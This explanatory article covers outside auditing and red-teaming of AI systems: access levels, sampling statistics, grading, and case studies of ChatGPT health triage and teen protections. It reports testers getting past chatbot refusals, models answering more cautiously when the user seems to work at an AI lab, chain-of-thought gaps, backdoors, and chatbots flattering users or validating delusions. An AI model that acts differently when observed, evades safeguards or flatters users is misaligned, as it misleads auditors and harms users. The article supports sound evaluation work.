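# Auditing and red-teaming AI systems from outside the developer: methods, access and the checking of results

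## What an outside audit of an AI system is

An outside audit of an AI system is a structured check of the system, or of a claim about it, by people the developer does not employ. The developer is the company or group that trains the underlying model and decides who may examine it. Some audits address one narrow question, such as whether a recruitment tool ranks women below men with the same record. Others cover a whole company and examine, for instance, whether its staff would notice if a model on the company's network began to misbehave. Users, business customers, insurers and governments rely on what developers say about their products, and few can check it themselves.

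Developers also test their own models, which they know well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of large AI developers, treats outside work as a complement to internal testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in self-testing. The company that judges whether a model is safe to release also wants to release it soon, and its safety teams come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they are partly arguing for their own trade, but the conflict is real. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, made the same complaint in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, saying that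 companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

A benchmark is narrower than an audit. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use the scores to compare models. A score is misleading if the questions were in the model's training data or if the tasks measure the wrong thing. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, a test of knowledge about pathogens may reflect general microbiology and be a poor measure of the ability to make a weapon. An auditor can use a benchmark as one test among several, but still has to justify any conclusion drawn from the score.

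Red-teaming, one method an audit may use, means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. A good red-teamer finds failures that a fixed list of questions would miss. However, the results depend heavily on the tester's skill, and as Brundage and colleagues note, the worst failure testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. Red-teaming also does not measure how often a system fails in ordinary use, because red-teamers do not ask ordinary questions. An audit needs repeated measurement to establish that, and for some claims it also needs internal records or interviews with staff.

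### The parts of a system and the kinds of access

Most of these systems contain a large language model. Training adjusts the model's weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at one moment in its training. When a user sends text, the model computes many more numbers, called its internal activity, to produce an answer. Many models first write a chain of thought, a working text that developers often hide from ordinary users. The model is combined with filters, which are separate programs that block certain questions or answers, and usually with hidden instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. The deployed model is this whole combination as users encounter it. Auditors can reach it through an app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send thousands of questions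 automatically.

The kind of access determines how much of this an auditor can see. Three of the usual terms for access come from software and security testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) added "outside-the-box".

| Kind of access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more |
| Grey-box | Do the same, and also see some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to words |
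| White-box | See all the weights and internal activity, and retrain the model |
| Outside-the-box | Read material around the model, such as training data, source code, logs and internal test results |

White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate and can accompany any of them. At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues.

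### An invented case, step by step

Audits vary widely in size, but each needs a claim or question, access to the system, tests, a result, a check of that result, and publication. Suppose a company sells a homework chatbot and says on its website that the chatbot never gives anyone under 18 advice on fasting to lose weight.

The auditor first has to turn that sentence into a claim that a test could refute. "Advice" might mean only a schedule with hours and days, or it might include a passing remark that some people skip breakfast. "Under 18" might refer to the birth date in the account or to an age the user mentions in conversation. The auditor writes the definitions down before testing, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the ones that give the more striking result.

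The auditor opens two ordinary accounts, one with a 15-year-old's birth date and one with a 35-year-old's, and notes the date and the version of the chatbot. These accounts give only black-box access, so the auditor cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model itself or from a filter.

The auditor first sends 1,000 different questions about fasting, phrased as teenagers might phrase them, each from both accounts. The adult account serves as a comparison. Without it, a clean record on the teenager's account might only mean that the chatbot doesn't discuss fasting with anyone. The auditor then red-teams the chatbot by asking for a story in which a coach hands an athlete a fasting plan, spreading a request over several messages, and trying other languages.

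Suppose that 4 of the 1,000 answers to the teenager's account contain a schedule, compared with 310 of the answers to the adult's account, and that the story about the coach works almost every time. The claim of "never" is then false, although the safeguard clearly has some effect.

Zero failures would have been harder to interpret. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. After a thousand clean answers, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.3%. If teenagers ask 100,000 such questions a day, that rate would mean about 300 failures a day. The calculation assumes that the auditor's questions resemble the teenagers'.

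Next, the auditor checks the result. A second person grades the answers without knowing which account received them. The auditor also resends the four failing questions twenty times each. Three fail again at least once, but the fourth never does, so the report has to describe that failure as rare or unexplained. Ideally, another team repeats the whole exercise. The Frontier Model Forum observes that such replication can expose scoring mistakes and a surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording. The company also sees the transcripts and may correct factual errors, such as a wrong birth date in a test account.

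The published report states the claim, the definitions, the dates, the version and the counts. It may leave out the exact wording of the story until the company has fixed the fault. The dates matter because developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

No one in this example needed the company's agreement. When an auditor works under contract, the developer grants access and can also influence the audit's timing, scope and publication.

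### From housing tests to language models

The method of comparing two accounts that differ only in age comes from the study of discrimination. The National Research Council's *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) describes the basic form, in which two testers, one white and one from a minority, match on everything relevant to the transaction and each make an inquiry. Turner and James write that people called early housing tests "audits" because they measured the practice of a community. Both testers asked the same housing provider about the same type of unit, and the organisers recorded each tester's treatment separately and immediately afterwards. The technique spread in the 1960s.

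It also moved from housing to jobs and consumer products. In *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, Riach and Rich survey more than 30 years of such experiments in 10 countries, which found rates of employment discrimination against non-whites above 25% in Australia, Europe and North America. Audit studies observe what people do because people tend to give socially acceptable answers when an interviewer asks them about discrimination, as Gaddis (2017) explains in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*.

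Critics of live testing pointed out that two testers never match exactly. Written applications that were identical except for the name partly solved this problem, and researchers automated them in the 2000s. Researchers soon began auditing software too. According to lecture slides from Penn HCI, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. A year later, *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) set out research designs for detecting discrimination on internet platforms, ranging from reading a platform's code to running fake user accounts. *A Social Science Audit for Facebook's News Feed?* (Social Science Space, 2014) reports that Sandvig took part in a discussion at Harvard that July on how the public can learn what part algorithms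 play in news feeds, search engines and airline booking systems.

AI systems suit the method in one respect better than employers do. An employer who receives hundreds of near-identical applications will become suspicious, whereas an auditor can easily put the same question to a chatbot over and over. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) goes further and calls the results of black-box audits guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That is too strong. It holds only if the auditor reaches the same model as everyone else and the model does not respond differently to auditors. The nonprofit AI lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab, a finding described by Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

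Outside tests of large language models before release began to attract attention in 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI gave several early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became the nonprofit METR. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote in its system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model, that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky capabilities.

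### METR and the stricter meaning of the word

In a 2024 statement correcting some readers who took that work for an audit, METR said it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything". It described the work on GPT-4 and on Anthropic's model Claude as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. METR explained that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It added that no one had formally committed to considering the findings when deciding on release, and that it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

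Brundage and colleagues take their idea of an AI audit from accounting rather than social science. A financial auditor sees confidential books, compares a company's statements with a recognised standard, and owes duties to investors and the public that outrank the client's wishes. In the AI version, the system card takes the place of the financial statement. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement of a system's properties and "verification" for confirming a specific claim. They use "audit" more narrowly, for a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. For the most capable systems, they also require deep access to non-public information.

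They wrote that auditing by that definition did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach the lowest of their proposed levels of assurance. In September 2026, Krywko reported that there was still no recognised standard for what a rigorous audit involves. METR itself has used other terms in the titles of its 2026 publications, such as "predeployment evaluation", "external review" and "red-teaming". In common use, though, "AI audit" covers everything from a student's experiment with a chatbot to months of work inside a company. The auditor's access and freedom to publish are therefore better guides than the label to how much weight a report deserves.

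### Who audits, and who pays

Academics and journalists work on university salaries, research grants or a newsroom's budget, so their income does not depend on a developer inviting them to test its system. They mostly test products that anyone can use, without special access.

Specialist nonprofits do much of the testing before release. METR studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, Apollo Research looks mainly for deception by models, Transluce emphasises white-box methods, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. These organisations are small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20, in a field of perhaps a few hundred full-time people, including those in government. They also reported that philanthropy and payments from frontier developers together fund most of the field.

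METR has stricter funding rules. It runs on donations, with a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model time from them. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction. Its first large institutional funding came through The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) assigned the money to methods for assessing how well AI systems can act as autonomous agents.

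Some outside auditors are commercial firms that work for clients. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) gives the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen as an example, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio. Governments also fund and run their own institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has far less. Both countries belong to the international network NAAIMES (2026), which dates from November 2024 and joins nine countries and the European Union.

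When a company pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the company happy. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that philanthropy does not remove the problem. Wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of these charities are close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. In Curi's report, AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to the work.

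Bak-Coleman documents connections but does not show that money altered any finding. The argument concerns whether the public can trust the findings, and Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. A ban on company money addresses only some of the reasons an outsider might trust it less.

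Some proposals would break the financial link between a developer and its auditor. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have developers pay into a common fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would collect the first contributions. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk, and by pools run by a regulator. They recommend none of these yet, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

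## Testing a deployed model through its public interface

An auditor with black-box access has to infer how a system behaves from a sample of its answers. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats this as a statistical problem. The auditor writes down a rule the system should follow, then estimates how often the system breaks it and how far off that estimate might be. In 2026, hospital doctors, a children's media nonprofit and several university groups tested ChatGPT and its rivals in this way. Most of the disputes that followed were about how they had built their tests.

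### Deciding what to count

To measure a worry such as "this chatbot gives dangerous health advice", an auditor must first specify which answers count as dangerous, and that choice can determine the audit's result. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether American defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who had not reoffended, the tool had wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied, also correctly, that in the same data, defendants with equal scores reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

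The auditor also needs to choose whether to measure the error rate per answer or per conversation, because the two figures can differ widely for the same system. If a chatbot gives a bad answer 2% of the time and the errors are independent, about a third of conversations with 20 answers will contain at least one bad answer (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33).

The prompts are a sample, so the measured rate applies only to questions of the kind sampled. Real users' questions would be the best source, but outsiders rarely have them. Experts can write cases with a known right answer, though these tend to be tidier than what real users type. A language model can quickly produce hundreds of variations, but many are near-copies of each other. Whatever the source, the auditor should fix the list of prompts before testing and draw from it at random.

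### Pairs, personas and long conversations

To test for unequal treatment, an auditor sends pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as the user's sex. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) adapt this method to dialect in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, using Amazon's chatbot Rufus as a case study. Changing only one attribute can be difficult, because rewriting a question in another dialect may also change its length or apparent urgency, and the chatbot may be responding to those changes instead of the dialect.

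Some products treat users differently according to what their accounts reveal about them, so auditors create accounts for invented people. For *Fake friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as three 13-year-olds with problems involving mental health, eating disorders or drugs. They worked through a fixed list of 20 prompts in conversations lasting up to two hours. In a later test with CNN, the group set up accounts on ten chatbots for two 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland. Eight of the ten chatbots helped to plan violent attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Such tests can collect hundreds of answers using only two or three invented people, so they provide weak evidence about teenagers in general.

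Other faults build up over a conversation. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusional or conspiratorial thinking. They wrote 14 opening messages involving conspiracy theories, mania or pseudo-science, and had another language model, Kimi K2, play the user for 20 turns. They tested each opening on two versions of ChatGPT, through both the app and the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants copied the messages into the app by hand. Graders then marked every answer for four desirable behaviours, such as pushing back, and four undesirable ones, such as treating a delusion as true, and rated their strength from 1 to 3.

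In the app, the older ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much undesirable behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely pushed back. Conversations with almost the same total score could develop differently from turn to turn, and a single average doesn't show this. The weak point of the design is that a language model, Kimi K2, simulated the user losing touch with reality. An actual person might break off the conversation or become more insistent.

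Instead of inventing users, auditors can ask real ones to donate their chat histories or to put a set question to the chatbot from their own accounts. Donated histories show what people ask and what a personalised product answers. They are poor for comparisons because every donor asks something different, and donors are probably not typical users. They also contain private information that the auditor has to protect. Set questions solve the comparison problem. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment of this kind, which found that identical prompts could get different answers in real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions than in calls that carried no user history.

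### The app or the API

Most researchers test through the API because it is fast, but most people use the model through an app. Besides hidden instructions and filters, the app may add web search, memory of earlier chats, and a routing step that sends some requests to a different version of the model.

Wang and colleagues measured the difference these layers make. They sent the same questions, drawn from nine benchmarks, to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the app and the closest matching API, five times each. They turned off memory and chat history, opened a fresh browser for each query, and submitted each question to both channels within seconds of each other so that the system could not be updated in between.

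Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app. For GPT 5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the difference between two successive versions of the model. The gap varied widely between tests. On a test of whether the model sides with the user in a moral dispute regardless of the facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points higher through the API, while on some other tests scores were higher in the app. The models' rankings also changed. On one language-understanding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Haiku through the API but slightly lower in the app.

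Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the app's behaviour by adding publicly circulated versions of its hidden instructions to their API requests. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's, but barely changed the gap in accuracy between the two. Part of that gap may exist because the companies run different checkpoints in the app and the API, which outsiders cannot rule out.

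Kirgis and colleagues found larger differences between the API and the app, and these ran in both directions. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much undesirable behaviour through the API as in the app, and referred users to outside help about 40 times less often. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. An auditor therefore cannot correct API results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and should test the app itself to support a claim about what users see. Where testing the app is impractical, Harvey and colleagues accept a copy built on the API, provided the auditor first runs a small manual test and confirms that the two behave alike.

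Testing the app introduces its own distortions. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, partly to avoid triggering bot detection. At that pace, 3,000 questions take 60 hours. Requests that fail under load also leave gaps in the data, and these may not be random if, for example, long answers time out more often. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 17 of 1,680 trials initially produced no response. The researchers reran them, recovered 11, and reported the other six as missing.

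Refusals are hard to interpret because either the model or a separate filter may have blocked the answer, and if it was a filter, a reworded question might get through. If one account sends many alarming questions in a short time, the company can also start treating that account differently, or ban it. Testing from a blank account makes comparisons cleaner because it limits personalisation, but a blank account is unlike those of most people who have used a chatbot for a year.

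### From answers to a rate

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. In the apps that Wang and colleagues tested, two attempts at one question agreed on whether the answer was right 94.8% of the time. Repeating a prompt shows how stable the behaviour is, but it adds much less information about the overall rate of bad answers than a new prompt does. Suppose an auditor asks 10 questions 50 times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the estimated rate is then 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.5 = 25.5 times what it would be with 500 different questions, so the 500 answers carry about as much information as 20 independent ones.

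With different prompts the arithmetic is simple. Suppose an auditor sends 500 prompts written as if by members of one group and 500 others written as if by members of another, and that 12% of the first group's answers are bad compared with 8% of the second's. The gap is 4 points. Its standard error is

√(0.12 × 0.88/500 + 0.08 × 0.92/500) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.3 to 7.7 points. The data are therefore compatible with a trivial gap and with one almost twice as large as the gap observed. The audit was also somewhat lucky. If the true rates are 12% and 8%, a test of this size produces an interval that excludes zero only a little more than half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes almost 900 prompts per group.

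Matched pairs give a more precise estimate from the same number of prompts. Suppose the 500 prompts in each group are the same questions with one attribute changed. Both answers are bad in 30 pairs, only the first group's answer is bad in another 30, and only the second group's is bad in 10. The rates are still 12% and 8%, but questions that are hard for both groups cancel out, and the interval for the difference narrows to roughly 1.5 to 6.5 points.

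Rare faults are much harder to measure. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 answers, the chance that 500 independent tests all miss it is 0.999^500, or about 61%. Missing a fault that the system has is called a false negative. By the 3/*n* rule used for the homework chatbot, finding no faults in 3,000 tests would put the rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

One confirmed failure shows that a fault exists but not how common it is, so a developer that promised only to make failures rare can reasonably ask for a rate. If testers find no failures, they can only set an upper limit on that rate.

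### Scoring the answers

Software can do most of the work of identifying bad answers when each answer is a letter or a number. Wang and colleagues had people check 1,280 machine-scored items and found 98.7% agreement. Free-text answers require judgement, so the usual method is to write a scoring guide with examples, have at least two people grade the answers blind, and measure how well they agree.

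Raw agreement can be misleading. If each of two raters marks 95% of answers harmless at random, they will agree on about 90% of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the lopsided example, two raters who agree on 92% of answers have a kappa of only about 0.16.

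Even trained people disagree on difficult material. In the delusion study, the two human graders' scores had a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours and 0.52 on the combined scores. Each agreed more closely with GPT-5, which had graded the same conversations, than with the other human. This shows that GPT-5 graded consistently, but not that its grades were correct. The study's main results were the same whichever grader Kirgis and colleagues used.

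Using a model to grade answers ("LLM-as-a-judge") makes large audits affordable, but it works badly for rare faults. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and the judge catches every dangerous answer but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. About ten in eleven flagged answers are then false alarms. A person has to read everything the judge flags, along with a random sample of what it passes.

High agreement between two models does not show that their grading is correct. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used two models to sort medical advice into four levels of urgency. On one set of cases, the models agreed 94.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.92. From another set, the researchers picked 24 answers, many of them chosen for their difficulty, and asked a doctor to grade them blind. The two models agreed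 on only 13 of these. When the researchers reviewed the disputed answers, they found that most of the doctor's disagreement was with the official answer key.

### Red-teaming the public product

Red-teamers usually begin with a list of seriously harmful outputs, such as usable instructions for a weapon or encouragement of self-harm, and try to get the model to produce each one by any method that works. Scorers have to distinguish between refusals, vague answers and answers that would help somebody do harm, so scoring often requires a subject expert.

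The number of attempts matters as much as the number of successes. A safeguard that fails on 1% of independent attempts will fail at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time. Skilled people do better because they learn from each refusal. In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a test of ChatGPT with simulated child users, in which 41% of answers were harmful. The figure was 82% when the testers used simple techniques to get round refusals, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The testers chose the topics, so neither figure is the rate an ordinary child would encounter, but the increase shows that it took little effort to weaken the safeguards.

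Coverage is harder to establish. A team can list the combinations of topic, language and conversation length it has tried, which at least shows which ones it has missed. It can also use a method from ecology to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. If 10 of the 40 failures found so far are each the only example of their kind, that chance is about 10/40, or 25%, which suggests the search is far from finished.

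Human testers are good at inventing new approaches but slow at the rest of the work. A model can instead write the attempts, read the replies and revise, while another model scores the results. This produces thousands of attempts, but they are often variations on a few ideas, and a weakness that neither model recognises goes unnoticed. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media that rates AI products for children, uses human experts and plans to turn their work into repeatable automated tests.

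A red team can also test only whether a failure is possible. Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that investigators at the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. When the harm is this serious, a policymaker may need to know only that it is possible.

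### An audit of health advice

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that advises people how urgently to see a doctor. Two days later doctors at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it through the web app. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms alone and one with test results added. Three physicians independently assigned the correct level of urgency, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and agreed closely (kappa 0.90).

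The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, a barrier such as lack of insurance, and a remark from a friend or relative that played the symptoms down or raised a false alarm. They ran each of the 60 cases in all 16 combinations, using a new conversation each time, which gave 960 answers. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of the four letters.

Half of the cases had a single correct level of urgency. ChatGPT Health got 93% of these right when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 77% when the patient should do so within a day or two. It did worse at the extremes. It told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, and it told 33 of 64 emergency patients (52%) that they could wait 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, a remark from friends or family raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. A banner offering crisis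 help appeared inconsistently. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt described only symptoms, and in none when the prompt also included normal laboratory results.

The 52% figure, which attracted the most attention, comes from 64 answers about four versions of just two illnesses, an asthma attack and a diabetic emergency. ChatGPT Health underrated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and the diabetic emergency in 5 of 32. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it underrated none of 128. Pooling all six illnesses would lower the rate to 17%. Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed for the clustering of answers in their statistics and reported the textbook cases, but two illnesses cannot represent emergencies in general. The evidence that ChatGPT Health underrates a worsening asthma attack is much stronger.

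The system underrated 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from about 8 points lower for Black patients to 14 points higher, so the audit could neither find discrimination nor rule out a serious amount of it.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the study did not reflect how people actually use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The company told DHInsights, a digital-health news site, that it had designed the tool for conversations in which users add details in response to follow-up questions. The Mount Sinai prompt did not allow for this. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already addressed the general objection, arguing that real patients leave out symptoms, so a system that errs when given clean information is unlikely to do better when information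 is missing.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested part of this objection on other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia. In their own asthma case, three of five models mostly failed to choose the letter for emergency care. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose it in 25 attempts. When the models could reply in prose, all five recommended emergency care every time, which looked like strong support for OpenAI.

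The same researchers then ran Mount Sinai's own 60 cases through six models, and the effect reversed. On the four emergency cases, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of answers with the original prompt and 50% in free text. All of the free-text failures told the patient to get care the same day, which the graders had to count as level C, and many answers depended on something the chatbot had asked the patient to check. Requiring a single letter hides that kind of conditional advice, while grading free text afterwards may penalise it. OpenAI's main objection remains unanswered because nobody in this exchange tested the back-and-forth conversation that the company says matters.

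Rates from other audits vary just as widely. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated 8% of high-risk cases and Grok 4.1 underrated 22%. These figures come from different cases and a different answer key, so they can't show whether ChatGPT has improved since January.

### An audit of protections for teenagers

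On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17 that includes alerts to parents about dangerous conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* compared ChatGPT before and after the launch. Its testers ran a full set of prompts on simulated teenagers' accounts in July and early August. After the launch they ran the same prompts on the same kinds of account, more than 4,000 in all. Such a comparison can isolate the effect of the new mode only if nothing else about ChatGPT changed in those weeks.

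ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for self-harm. However, it failed to refer the user to crisis services in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers judged that it should have. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after the user claimed to be 13. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived. In total, the test triggered two parent alerts across 450 prompts (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. It discloses that some of its funding comes from companies whose products it evaluates, and says that it keeps full editorial control.

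OpenAI disputed the method, as Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids*. It said that much of the alert testing took place before the parent's and teenager's accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. It also said that its age prediction deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, and that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in crisis hotline information displayed to under-18s over the period.

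The reply on referrals does not answer the criticism. A system can send more hotline messages overall and still miss a quarter of the cases that need one, and outsiders cannot inspect the data. The reply on age prediction partly reflects a disagreement about what the product should do, since the institute counts a stated age of 13 as sufficient and OpenAI does not.

The institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations behind them, and concluded that alerts depend on accumulated history. But those accounts would also have had time to finish linking, so OpenAI's explanation fits the same observation. An auditor could test the two explanations by linking new accounts, leaving them idle for several days, and only then starting the conversations. If alerts arrived, the delay in linking would explain why the institute's newer accounts had produced none. If none arrived,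 that would suggest the institute was right, and that a teenager could be in danger for weeks before a parent received an alert.

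## Levels of access: the model, information about it, and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about the model, and time to use both. A developer can provide plenty of one and little of another. The Youth AI Safety Institute, for example, had access to OpenAI's chatbot but could not have checked the company's data on crisis hotline messages by asking the chatbot more questions.

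They combine the three into Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, which they propose as an interpretation of "appropriate" in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The levels apply to tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including several checkpoints, versions without refusal training, the chain of thought, and a switch for the filters | Hidden instructions, dangerous subjects in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, how the filters work | At least 20 working days | Minor updates, or new models that pose little large-scale risk |
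| AL2 | AL1, plus word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses, and retraining on the evaluator's own data | AL1, plus tool settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | AL2, plus all internal activity, retraining towards any goal, and direct access to the filters | AL2, plus a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds | More than 20 working days | Very large jumps in capability, release decisions that depend on the result, or cases where privacy tools can protect the model |

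Charnock and colleagues class retraining through a developer's interface as grey-box access, although many writers count it as white-box. They judge that developers can already provide AL2. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

The definitions of these levels still vary. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but moves the raw chain of thought and the hidden instructions from AL1 to AL2. An evaluator who reports "AL1 access" should therefore also list what the developer provided.

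### What each kind of access makes possible

If a public model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether it is capable of doing so. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and can switch off the filters around it. The evaluator can then measure what someone could get from the model after defeating its safeguards. The evaluator can also run the same prompts with the filters on and off to measure how much protection the filters add.

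In June 2026, testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no access to a version without filters. The filters blocked some of their test prompts and sent others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes. Several organisations said they could not fully evaluate the model.

The chain of thought helps evaluators tell whether a model tried a task and failed or decided not to try, since the final answer can look the same in both cases. Evaluators also search it for dangerous plans and for remarks that the situation looks like a test. Finding neither is weaker evidence than finding one, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

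Word probabilities save sampling. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product

*P*(answer) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ,

where each *p* is the probability of one token given those before it. Suppose a dangerous answer has five tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The model will give that exact answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, whereas one who can read the probabilities can calculate the figure from a single pass. The calculation covers only one wording, however, and a dangerous answer usually has many.

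Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity can look for information that does not appear in its output. They can use a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern such as "this is a lie" in the model's internal numbers. White-box access also provides gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output. Evaluators can use gradients to search systematically for a hidden behaviour instead of guessing at prompts. According to Charnock and colleagues, black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

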